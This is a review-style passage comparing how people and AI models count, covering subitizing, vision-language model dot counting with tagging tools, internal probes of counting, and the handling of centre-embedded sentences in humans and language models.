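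Estimation needs no such training. Its errors follow Weber's law, growing in proportion to the number of items. Revkin, Piazza and colleagues found, in *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?*, that the standard deviation of people's answers was about 23% of the average answer for groups of 20 to 70 dots, or about 5 dots for a group of 20 and 14 for a group of 60. Chesney and Gelman (2012) found, in *Visual nesting impacts approximate number system estimation*, that people gave lower estimates and took longer when more of the items were nested inside others.

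| Way of judging | Numbers it covers | Time | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subitizing | Up to three or four | 40–100 ms per item | Almost none |
| Estimating | Any | One quick judgement | Grow in proportion to the number |
| Counting | Any | 250–350 ms per item | Skipped or repeated items |

### Whether subitizing is a separate mechanism

Subitizing might just be estimation at its most precise. An estimate that is typically off by a fifth is off by less than one dot when there are two or three dots, so it would usually round to the right answer.

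Revkin and colleagues tested this idea with 18 adults. In one task people named the number of dots in groups of 1 to 8. In the other the groups had 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 dots, and people answered only in tens. The ratio of 4 to 3 is the same as 40 to 30, so the two tasks should be equally hard for an estimator that follows Weber's law. The dots appeared briefly before a flickering pattern covered them, and people had one second to answer, which is too little time to count. They practised both tasks with feedback, because few people are used to naming groups in tens.

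The error rate was close to zero for one to four dots and rose steeply from five. In the other task, errors were frequent even with 20 and 30 dots. The overall error rates in the two tasks were 21% and 51%.

The researchers also measured how well people could tell which of two groups had more dots. On average, the results implied an internal estimate with a standard deviation of 0.18 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 18%. A person who relied on this estimate alone would mistake four dots for another number about 48% of the time, because the midpoint between log 4 and log 5 is only 0.11 above log 4, and the midpoint between log 3 and log 4 is only 0.14 below it. In practice, people almost never misnamed four dots. Those with more precise estimates of large groups did not have a higher subitizing limit (the correlation was −0.03), although they were more accurate with five to seven dots.

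There is also evidence against a separate mechanism for small numbers. Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) found in *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* that a second task demanding attention affected people's judgements of small and large groups alike. They conclude that a single mechanism, which needs attention, handles both. Revkin and colleagues mention another experiment, in which people saw a numeral and tapped that many times without counting. The relative spread in the number of taps was no smaller for small numbers than for large ones.

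The case for a separate mechanism for small numbers is stronger when people see a group of dots all at once, because estimation alone cannot explain why they make almost no errors up to four. The result from Vetter and colleagues counts mainly against one version of this idea, Trick and Pylyshyn's proposal that the visual system picks out a few objects in parallel before attention is involved. There could still be a separate mechanism that needs attention. It is unclear what that mechanism would be, and Pelland (2024) writes in *Subitizing, Visual Indexes, and Attention* that hundreds of studies have not identified the systems responsible.

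### Counting dots in images

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine of them on drawings of black dots and on photographs. They summarised each model's results with R80, the largest number of dots for which the model gives the exact number at least 80% of the time. They calculated R80 after smoothing the results so that accuracy never rises as the number of dots increases.

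The table also shows how accurate each model was on a shared set of 50 drawings with up to 60 dots, both when it only gave a number and when it could mark the dots first. Pointing error is the typical distance between a mark and its dot or object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

| Model | R80 (95% interval) | Pointing error | Accuracy, number only | Accuracy, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
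| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 34.1 | 66% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 11.9 | 52% | 38% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 29.4 | 54% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 8.7 | 48% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 5.1 | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 40.4 | 48% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 33.9 | 72% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 10.7 | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 1.6 | 100% | 94% |

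Grok 4.20's R80 of 3 is probably too low. It is hard to reconcile with Jia and colleagues' report that all nine models were at ceiling with up to four dots, and Grok 4.20 was right on more of the 50 drawings than any of the five models with an R80 of 6 or 7. Grok 4.20 was also one of four models tested on only about three drawings for each number of dots, so a single mistake could change its R80 a lot.

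Photographs were harder. On pictures of 8 to 80 objects, such as apples, accuracy ranged from 11% to 52%. Even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time when a picture had more than 60 objects. Most errors were undercounts.

A model with an R80 of 150 may be counting the dots rather than estimating their number at a glance. Although the models were told to give only a number, several still produced hidden reasoning first. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden tokens per answer, and 3,146 for drawings with 150 dots, or about 21 tokens per dot, which is enough for some form of counting. When Jia and colleagues switched reasoning off, the R80 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 7 to 4 and that of GPT-5 mini from 7 to 2. The two Qwen models used no hidden reasoning.

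### Why marking each item seldom helped

Children count more accurately when they point at or touch each item. Jia and colleagues gave the models a similar aid. A model could specify a position in the image, and a simple program would draw a numbered tag there and return the picture. Other tools could enlarge part of the image, grey out items or add a grid. None of these tools recognised objects, so the model had to find every item itself.

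Tags seldom helped. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, four of the nine models did better with tags, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 66% to 79%, was clearly not due to chance. No model improved reliably on crowded photographs. On the dot drawings, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved and four models got clearly worse.

Inaccurate pointing explains much of this. When they used tags, the four models with a pointing error of about 30 or more lost an average of 20.5 percentage points on the dot drawings, while the other five lost 3.6. GPT-5 mini left 79 of every 100 items untagged and put 32 tags where there was nothing to count.

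Models that could point accurately mostly failed by leaving items out. On crowded photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects but tagged only about 4 twice. After each round of tagging, the program prompted it to check for untagged objects, but the model added a second round in only 17% of runs. Removing this prompt raised its accuracy from 40% to 46%. With the prompt, the model more often gave a count higher than its number of tags, and those counts were right only 17% of the time.

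Some models did not use their tags to answer. GPT-5 mini's final number matched its tag count in 65% of runs, and Grok 4.5's in 37%. To test whether the models that tagged more accurately were counting their tags, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag after the first round. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged that item again in 84% of runs. Its final answer also equalled the number of tags visible in the image in 84% of runs, whether or not it had placed that many. This is good evidence that the model based its answer on the visible tags.

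Seeing the tags added little to accuracy, however. When models instead wrote a list of coordinates and never saw them drawn, they did at least as well as with tags in 11 of 15 comparisons. The benefit of tags is that a person can see which items the model missed.

### Where the count gets lost

A model that gives the wrong number may have failed to register some of the objects, combine them into a total, or turn the total into a number word. Pang, Hou and colleagues (May 2026) tried to distinguish these failures in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*.

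They first trained a small model of their own, which let them control what it had seen. Its tasks were to count the black stones among white ones in images of Go boards and to count characters in text. The training boards had at most 49 black stones, but the texts had up to 99 of the characters to be counted, so the model had practised writing every number up to 99.

| Number to count | Counting characters in text | Counting stones on a board |
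|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 100% | 100% |
| 50–99 | 100% | 0% |
| 100–120 | Collapsed | 0% |

Pang and colleagues tested whether the model had encoded the extra stones by training a simple detector on the output of its vision layers to predict whether each point on the board held a black stone. They trained the detector only on boards with up to 49 stones, yet the sum of its predictions matched the correct count on boards with as many as 120. When they blanked out the vectors for up to five stones on ordinary boards, the model's answer dropped by exactly the number of stones blanked out, so the model was using this information.

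This rules out a failure to register the stones, but it does not show that the model had a total, because the researchers did the adding. There is better evidence of a total from a second test, in which the model had to decide whether a board and a piece of text contained the same number of items. The model never named the number correctly for 50 to 99 stones, but its accuracy on this second test stayed above 70% across that range, with a decline starting partway through. It must have had at least a rough total to compare.

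Pang and colleagues conclude that the model fails at the last step, when it turns the total into a number word. Consistent with this, the wrong answers clustered on 49, the largest number in the training images, and on small numbers such as 5 and 6, and some replies were empty. Counting in images and counting in text also relied on separate sets of attention heads in 74% of cases. The model had evidently learned separate rules for images and text instead of one general rule for counting, and each rule worked only for the numbers in its own training examples, much like the bracket rule with a cap on depth.

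The same detector gave similar results on Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained model. On small boards, the model's accuracy at counting stones fell quickly above five and was near zero by 15, while its accuracy on text stayed above 50%. The detector's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The detector worked almost perfectly on the first 40 layers of the language part and slightly worse on the last 20. Pang and colleagues again attribute the failure to the last step, but the evidence is weaker here because it shows only that the model retains information about each stone, and the model may never have added the stones up.

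Fu, Li and colleagues (*Numerosity VLM*, 2026) found a similar pattern in seven open models. A simple classifier could read the number of objects from early vision layers, and the differences between models had more to do with their language parts. Some of the classifiers used an average over all positions in the image. This average rises with the number of objects, so taking it does part of the adding for the model. The best model answered 84% of questions correctly, but it only had to choose from twelve numbers between 1 and 100. The four largest were 29, 46, 74 and 100, so a good estimate was enough.

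### Counting repeated symbols in text

To test counting in text, a researcher can write a row such as `a, a, a, a` and ask how many there are. Dai and Fan turned this into a test called Stable Counting Capacity and gave it to 126 model variants without access to tools (*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, May 2026).

The test begins with 16 rows of random lengths between 26 and 38. A model passes if its answers are off by less than 1.6 on average, which is 5% of 32, the middle of that range. It then gets longer rows until it fails, and the test narrows down the limit by trying lengths between the last pass and the failure. The allowed error grows with length, so a model may still make small errors at lengths within its stable capacity.

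Every model had a counting limit far below the amount of text it could accept. Answers generally followed the true count until close to the limit, then jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far from them. About 5% of all replies contained no valid number.

Dai and Fan also tried a version with nested structure. Each record has a key, a path of nested brackets and some distracting symbols. A record is a match if its key equals the innermost symbol of its path. For example, with the path `[k(m[r7])]`, the key `r7` is a match and the key `k` is not. The model has to give the total number of matches. The best model remained stable up to 416 matches and then failed in the same sudden way. Because the limit is a number of matches, the result measures how long a model can keep a total while checking each record, not how deep a path it can handle.

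A later version of the study uses a stricter definition. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models about every length in turn, starting from one, and set the limit where exact answers stopped being the majority. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the limit, or about five items for a limit of 50. They also repeated the test five times for ten of the models, including these:

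| Model | Original limit | Limits in five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89–100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 96–114 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 101–103 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 159–179 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 | 328–341 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 348–370 |

The repeat tests started at 80% or more of the original limit, so they could not detect a much earlier failure. Tests that started from short rows varied more, and one result could differ by 20–30% from the others for the same model.

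The limits also depended on details unrelated to number. One model could count the letter `a` up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Changing the separator would not have this effect on a person who has learned to count. Even so, models that did well with one symbol or separator tended to do well with the others.

### Why identical items are difficult

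The averaging method that works for brackets fails on a row of identical symbols, because the average of 50 equal values is the same as the average of 100. A network can still get the count if there is one different symbol at the start. If attention is spread evenly over this symbol and n others, the first symbol gets a weight of

1 / (n + 1).

The weight is 1/51 for 50 items and 1/52 for 51, a difference of about 0.0004. Between 500 and 501 items, it is only 0.000004, so longer rows require more precise numbers, as longer bracket strings do. A model could also use position information, since the position of the last item gives the length of the row. In the May study, Dai and Fan list limited precision and position encodings among the possible causes of the failures but do not settle on one.

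Limited precision would at first make a model confuse 50 with 49 or 51, so it cannot by itself explain jumps to 500. McCoy and colleagues' account of shift ciphers may help explain them. When the input gives a model little usable information about the answer, what is common in text has more influence, and round numbers are common. The same explanation would also fit the Go-board model's tendency to answer 49, though neither study tested it.

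Some errors have a different pattern. In the later version, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond the limit were exactly 100 too low. The errors persisted when the model had to write the number in words or with spaces between the digits, so the format of the final answer does not cause them. The model reasons before it answers, and it may count in groups and leave one out.

### Inside Gemma 3 and other open models

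Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal vectors researchers can read and change. The model first miscounted at 27 items and soon began to repeat answers such as 60 and, for longer rows, 100.

They looked for a direction in the vectors along which position corresponds to the count, and found one in each of the four layers they checked, between layers 16 and 53. Position along this direction rose linearly with the number of items up to the limit, but the pattern disappeared beyond it.

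To find out which vectors affect the answer, they ran the model on a row of 10 items and replaced some of its vectors with those from rows of other lengths. Replacing the vectors of the items themselves strongly changed the answer around layer 31 of 62. Replacing just the vector at the final position, right before the answer, changed the answer only around layers 51 to 53. The model therefore seems to build up the count across the items in its middle layers, then move it to the final position in later layers.

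Dai and Fan then tried to repair wrong answers by shifting the final vector to the correct position along the counting direction. This did not reliably restore the right number in 40 trials. The direction reflects the count, but the model's answer also depends on other things.

In the later version they studied six other open models, which lost the count less completely. In the earliest layer they examined, the signal still rose with the number of items beyond the limit, though less steeply. In the last layer it fell as the number rose. Some information about the count therefore survived in the early layers but did not reach the answer. This resembles the Go-board result and the bracket errors that Rai and colleagues studied, in which a model answered wrongly although some of its components had favoured the right token. But the surviving signal was too imprecise to give exact counts, so using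 it better would not be enough to fix the problem.

### Extra reasoning

Extra reasoning made little difference to these limits. In the May study, reasoning variants often used several times as many tokens for small gains, and sometimes did worse. The later version compares 77 pairs, each made up of the same model with reasoning on and off. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

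Models varied widely around the median. Among the six open models whose internals Dai and Fan examined, reasoning raised the limit by 64% in one and 113% in another, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it by 40% in one that kept recounting in groups until it ran out of tokens.

Dai and Fan attribute the poor median result to the items being identical. A model can write "37 so far", but nothing in the row shows which `a` was the thirty-seventh, so it cannot find where to resume. Reasoning helped much more on a task in which the model reads a list of swaps among four objects and reports where the objects end up. Each swap is different, so the model can write the positions after each one and find the next in the list. Across 13 models, reasoning increased the number of swaps they could follow by a median factor of 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting.

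A model could number the items in a row while copying them, but models also lose their place when they copy. Two models asked only to copy a row failed after a few hundred items. This was more than they could count, so numbering the items while copying might raise their counting limits somewhat.

Models can also miscount when the items differ. Dai and Fan asked the six open models to count one symbol among others. When the models answered immediately, they were right only 10–48% of the time, even with counts well below their limits for rows of identical items.

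Counting a row of letters has little practical use, but a model's counting limit may be related to its other abilities. Dai and Fan compared this limit with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Across 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after adjusting for general ability. This was the largest positive correlation among the 66 benchmarks searched, and it remained statistically significant after correcting for the size of the search. However, the sample is small, and the correlation does not show that counting is necessary for long tasks.

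They also tested whether counting competes with other tasks. In the May study, a model made more counting errors when it had to answer a reasoning or coding question at the same time, much as people do when given a second task. More careful tests in the later version gave weaker support. In each of the two models tested, only one kind of extra task lowered the counting limit more than control tasks of similar length did, and in one model the difference could have been chance.

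### How far the comparison with people goes

People and models are both nearly perfect with up to four dots, but this is weak evidence that they use the same mechanism. In adults, the subitizing limit is always close to four. Models' limits range from a handful of dots to 150, and up to 627 symbols in text. These limits can change severalfold with the choice of separator. Small numbers are also probably the most common in captions and other training text, which would be enough to make models good at them.

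Beyond the limit, people's errors stay proportional to the number of items. If the spread of 23% also holds for 100 dots, about two-thirds of people's answers would be between 77 and 123, and an answer of 500 would be extraordinary. In text, models count exactly up to much larger numbers than people do, but then give answers that are as far off as 500 would be for 100 dots. With images, their errors are more like people's. Qwen3-VL-32B's answers on the Go boards were widely scattered and drifted away from the true number, and most models undercount large groups, as untrained people do.

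A fair comparison also depends on how much time each has. A person who sees dots for a fifth of a second cannot count them, and a model that must answer at once is in a similar position. Letting a model reason first is more like leaving the dots on the screen. When the dots stay visible, people switch to counting, which takes longer but works for any number as long as they keep their place, for example by crossing off each item with a pencil.

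Models sometimes make this switch. Jia and colleagues read 30 written answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash for drawings with 80 or more dots. In six of them, the model tallied the dots row by row and got the exact number every time. In the other 24, it divided the drawing into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. Only eight of those totals were exact. The comparison is not quite fair, because tallying by rows is easiest when the dots are in neat rows. But it suggests that the model could count exactly and often estimated instead. As a result, asking for written steps lowered its R80 from 150 to 80.

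A model's accuracy on different arrangements of dots also shows when it is going through them one by one. Children count orderly groups more accurately than scattered ones. With tags, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right on 90% of regular patterns and 71% of clustered ones. Without tags, it was right on only 51% of regular patterns and 67% of clustered ones, so its quick answers probably did not come from going through the dots one by one.

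Even with tags, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had not mastered counting as children eventually do. When it tagged the same dots in the opposite order, it reached the same total only 44% of the time, compared with 65% when it repeated the original order. Part of the drop occurred because the unfamiliar direction made the task harder. Order made almost no difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was consistent in 86% of cases with the order reversed and 87% with it repeated.

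A model is therefore most likely to get an exact count if it can tell the items apart or mark them accurately, and if it tallies them. Identical letters in a row are hard to tell apart or mark, however much the model writes. Calling a program to count avoids this problem. People have an easier fallback when counting than when reading sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, which they find hard to follow even when every word is familiar.

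## Nested sentences in people and language models

A writer can nest one clause inside another by placing it between a noun and its verb. Linguists call this centre embedding. The table starts with a plain sentence and adds one clause at each level.

| Level | Sentence | Which noun goes with which verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The letter arrived. | letter–arrived |
| 1 | The letter that the clerk posted arrived. | clerk–posted, letter–arrived |
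| 2 | The letter that the clerk that the manager hired posted arrived. | manager–hired, clerk–posted, letter–arrived |
| 3 | The letter that the clerk that the manager that the owner trusted hired posted arrived. | owner–trusted, manager–hired, clerk–posted, letter–arrived |

The nouns and verbs pair up like opening and closing brackets, so a stack is enough to work out who did what. In the level-three sentence, the stack holds four nouns just before "trusted". The verbs "trusted", "hired", "posted" and "arrived" then remove the owner, the manager, the clerk and the letter, in that order.

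"The owner trusted the manager that hired the clerk that posted the letter that arrived" describes the same events and also has three added clauses, but is easy to follow. Every verb comes right after the noun or "that" it belongs to, so the reader never has to remember several nouns while waiting for their verbs.

Clauses added at the end of a sentence also become rarer with depth. *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, which draws on English, Finnish, German and Swedish texts, finds that each level is about one-seventh as common as the one before, down to level four or five. Centre embedding is shallower. In Fred Karlsson's 2007 corpus counts, it reached at most three levels in writing and almost never went beyond one in speech. The limit in writing may partly reflect how much text Karlsson could search, since much larger collections show no sharp limit on how deeply clauses of all kinds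 can nest.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

Many readers lose track at level two, and they may not notice when a verb is missing. "The letter that the clerk that the manager hired arrived" has three nouns but only two verbs, leaving "the clerk" without one. Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that people can perceive ungrammatical sentences like this as grammatical. They attributed this to limited memory, which makes readers forget part of the structure before they reach the end.

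People can fail at a task even when they know the rule, so their failures with nested sentences don't prove that the rules of English stop at one or two levels. In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), George Miller and Noam Chomsky distinguished a person's knowledge of a language from their behaviour, and compared it with knowledge of arithmetic. Someone who knows how to multiply will usually fail to multiply two six-digit numbers mentally, but can do it on paper. Linguists call the knowledge competence and its use performance. Victor Yngve had proposed in 1960 that speakers can keep only about seven unfinished parts of a sentence in memory.

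Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, give several reasons to attribute the difficulty of centre embedding to memory. People find each further level harder than the last, whereas a grammar with a maximum depth, like the capped bracket rule, would produce a sharp cutoff. A pronoun in the innermost clause, as in "the clerk that she hired", can also make a sentence easier without changing its depth. Finally, an ungrammatical string such as "John ate apple the" sounds wrong without the feeling of effort that centre embedding produces.

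These observations fit a memory limit well, but they don't rule out lack of practice. People almost never come across sentences with two or more levels of centre embedding, so they have had little chance to get better at understanding them.

### Whether models have a similar gap

Ziv and colleagues argue that current language models show no meaningful gap between competence and performance. A person who misreads a level-two sentence may get it right with more time or with pencil and paper. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how a model handles such sentences. If they are right, models cannot explain why people find each level harder than the last.

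They also point out that a model gives the probability of the next word, not a judgement about grammar. A level-three sentence is grammatical but improbable, while "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" contains a common mistake. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang compared people's judgements of centre-embedded sentences with probabilities from GPT-2 and Gemma 2. The probabilities distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but did not reproduce people's categorical judgements.

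The main target of this argument is Steven Piantadosi's proposal that language models are good theories of human language. A model could fail as a theory of how people read and still handle nested sentences well. Daniel Hardt suggested in 2025 that a model without human memory limits might come closer to pure competence than people do. In his tests, GPT-4 remained accurate at three to four levels of nesting. On this view, a strong model has no gap because nothing prevents it from applying the rule.

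In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) favours a similar explanation from Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen. A transformer can use attention to look up any earlier word directly, however many words come in between. A person has to remember the word, and other nouns can interfere with that memory.

### A dispute over training

Researchers can use agreement between nouns and verbs as a simple test of how well a model handles nested sentences. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the singular "watches" agrees with "father" and the plural "know" agrees with "boys". A model that gives "watch" a higher probability than "watches" has probably connected the verb to the wrong noun.

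*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) compared people with a recurrent network on such sentences. Earlier work on an English network had found that only two of its 1,300 units carried grammatical number across long gaps, one for singular and one for plural. Once these units had stored the number of "boys", they would be unable to store the number of "father" as well. The researchers therefore predicted that such a network would fail on the inner verb if a phrase such as "under the tree" separated it from its noun.

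The prediction held for an Italian network, whose accuracy on some inner verbs was below chance. Italian speakers who looked for agreement errors in the same kinds of sentence also did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its noun. Their accuracy, however, stayed above chance.

Transformers did much better on short nested sentences. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and other models on English sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are ...". The models chose the right form of the inner verb almost every time. When three words were added, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...", accuracy fell below chance for some combinations of singular and plural.

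The hardest combination for GPT-2 had a singular noun between two plural ones, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets ...". The right continuation is "holds", but the models usually gave "hold" a higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the plural nouns must have biased the models toward the wrong verb. The models still did better than chance on the outer verb. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers' syntactic processing is more brittle than people's.

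Lampinen argued in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024) that the comparison between people and models was uneven. People practised on 40 sentences before the main test and received feedback after every answer, while the models received no examples or instructions. The models had also learned from internet text, which contains jokes, careless posts and many grammatical errors, so the most probable next word is not always the correct one.

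Lampinen therefore put a short prompt before each test sentence. One prompt was two correct sentences, "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable", neither of which has the extra phrase that had caused errors. Without a prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did worse than chance in two conditions. With the two-sentence prompt, it made fewer errors than the trained people in every condition, and with an eight-sentence prompt, its error rate was below 10% in all of them. A model a tenth of the size also did better than people. A search of the training data found none of the test sentences.

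Two harder versions tested distance and depth separately. Adding two more plural phrases right before the inner verb raised Chinchilla's errors only slightly, to less than 20%. Making the nesting deeper, by adding another plural noun and an unfinished clause at the start, raised errors much more. Even then, the model made fewer errors than people had made on the easier, shallower sentences.

The prompt helped even when none of its eight sentences had a nested clause, so the model probably did not learn the structure from it. More likely, the prompt signalled that careful grammar should follow, which let the model use an ability it already had. This would be a gap between what a model can do and what it does in a particular test, but with a different cause from the memory limit in people.

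Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people did not do clearly better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences after training. Their results seemed to improve with repetition, but only 55 people had completed the experiment and each saw the hardest combination five times, so the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The data are too limited to show that untrained people guess, but they undermine the claim that people have an advantage without practice. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise concludes that people may need some experience with the task to do well on the most complex cases.

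Some differences between the people and the models remain even with the prompt. The people read Italian and could report an error at any point up to the end of the sentence, while the models read English and had to choose the verb immediately. Models have also seen far more language than people have. Ziv and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's training text equals about 730 years of what a child hears, at 30,000 words a day. Lampinen's result shows that a model can become very good at agreement in nested sentences, but not that it can do so from as little language as a person has seen or heard.

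### Sentences whose meaning gives no help

A model could choose correctly between "hold" and "holds" by knowing only whether one noun is singular or plural, without working out who did what in the rest of the sentence. Questions about the events test more of the structure, but a reader can often guess the answers from the meaning of the words. In "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", a reader can safely guess that the bicycle fell over.

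*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test of how much models rely on such guesses. It has 360 sentences with one to six levels of centre embedding. At each level, 30 sentences describe plausible events and 30 describe implausible ones with the same syntax, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Each noun comes with six questions, for a total of 9,720. A system that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

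The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80% at level one to between 24% and 52% at level six. The two versions gave similar results at levels one and two, but from level three onwards the models did better on plausible sentences, and by level six the average difference was more than nine percentage points.

The difference was much larger for the easiest questions, which ask what someone did or who did something. The table gives Claude's accuracy on these questions.

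| Level | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude did fairly well on plausible sentences with six levels, but the implausible column suggests that much of this success came from knowing what animals, vehicles and people usually do rather than from following the nesting. Hardt's earlier test did not control for plausibility, so GPT-4's good results at three or four levels could have the same explanation.

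But the two versions differ in more than plausibility. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while an algorithm built the implausible ones from verbs typical of one animal, vehicle or occupation, which led to phrases such as "trumpeted at echolocated". This unusual vocabulary might make the implausible sentences harder, but it can't easily explain why the difference grows at deeper levels, since the level-one sentences use the same kinds of verb and the difference for Claude was only 3.8 points there.

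Claude also did not rely on meaning alone. At level six, it still answered 43% of the easy questions about implausible sentences correctly, even though each sentence has seven nouns and seven verbs to choose from. Other evidence suggests that models represent syntax. *Language Log's LLMs and tree-structuring* describes a 2025 experiment in which 372 people and several language models had to infer from one example which words to delete from a sentence. Both the people and the models tended to delete whole grammatical units rather than other strings of words.

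Accuracy on CenterBench varied greatly with the type of question. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on "What did X do?" was 78.8% for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. For questions about the consequence of something's "involvement", it was 14.8% and 20.4%, the reverse of the usual pattern. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations lead models away from the actual chain of events. Unclear questions may also contribute. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer about the consequence of the dog's involvement is "none", but a careful reader might well answer that the dog barked.

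The paper also reports a median difference of 26.8 points between the versions for Claude. This is hard to reconcile with the much smaller average differences, unless it is a median of absolute differences. The results for particular levels and question types are easier to interpret.

On the easy questions, reasoning almost removed Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences, with the largest gains on deep, implausible ones. This is evidence against Ziv and colleagues' claim about time, at least if writing intermediate steps counts as extra time. But even with reasoning, Claude scored only about 60% on the hardest questions at level six, and the other two models gained more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. In one case, Gemini refused to give the answer the syntax required because no one in the sentence "directly reads rights to the mailman".

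Madhusudan and colleagues also gave some of the sentences to 24 people. On plausible sentences, the people answered 83% of questions correctly at level one, 67% at level two, 39% at level three and 72% at level four. Each figure comes from three people who each answered six questions about the same sentence. The rise at level four probably means that this sentence happened to be easier or its readers better, not that four levels are easier than three. The paper contrasts people's variable response to plausibility with the steady pattern in models, but the sample is too small to support this.

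### Testing people and models on the same sentences

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) released a larger comparison in the same month as CenterBench, titled *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They collected 5,380 answers from people and tested 31 models. One of their seven structures is centre embedding at level two, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". All three nouns refer to people, so meaning gives little help in answering a question such as "Who did the student like?"

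The other structures are difficult for different reasons:

- Garden-path sentences, of which there are four types, lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" at first seems to be what the man hunted.
- Depth-charge sentences combine several negative words. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that people can ignore every head injury, but most people understand the opposite.
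- Interference sentences have two similar nouns that are easy to confuse, as in "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain".

| Accuracy | People | Llama 11B | Llama 90B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre embedding, level two | 32.3% | 62% | 88% | 90% | 98% |
| Interference | 36.9% | 82% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Depth charge | 28.0% | 38% | 43% | 63% | 83% |
| Garden path (average of four types) | 25.8% | 60.3% | 33.3% | 59.0% | 46.8% |

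GPT-5 was set to a low level of reasoning for these results, because its developer does not let users turn reasoning off.

The strongest models clearly outperformed people on centre embedding, but the test conditions strained people's memory. Each word appeared alone for 0.4 seconds, so people could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and failing to answer counted as wrong. A model has access to the whole sentence while it answers. The low human score therefore measures reading under pressure, not how well people could work out the sentence on paper.

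Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that models do well on centre embedding and interference because they have more working memory than people. Garden-path sentences instead require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation, and more memory doesn't help with that. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly.

The questions may also have lowered some of the garden-path scores. After the sentence about the deer, the expected answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is no, but the sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted, and a deer is a reasonable guess. People gave the expected answer only 13.3% of the time. They still gave it only 19.1% of the time after reading "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which does not mislead readers in the same way. Misreading can therefore account for only a small part of the low score.

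The depth-charge results show that people, like the models tested in CenterBench, let plausibility override a sentence's literal meaning. GPT-5 followed the literal meaning of depth-charge sentences far more often than people did.

Each difficult sentence also had an easier counterpart. For centre embedding, one such counterpart was "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat", which describes the same events without making the reader remember several nouns before reaching their verbs. People did better on the easier versions, and so did models of intermediate strength. Weak models did badly on both versions, and the strongest did well on both. On centre embedding, the Llama models with up to 11 billion parameters showed the human pattern, but those with 90 billion did not. A researcher's conclusion about whether models resemble people could therefore depend on the size of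 the models tested.

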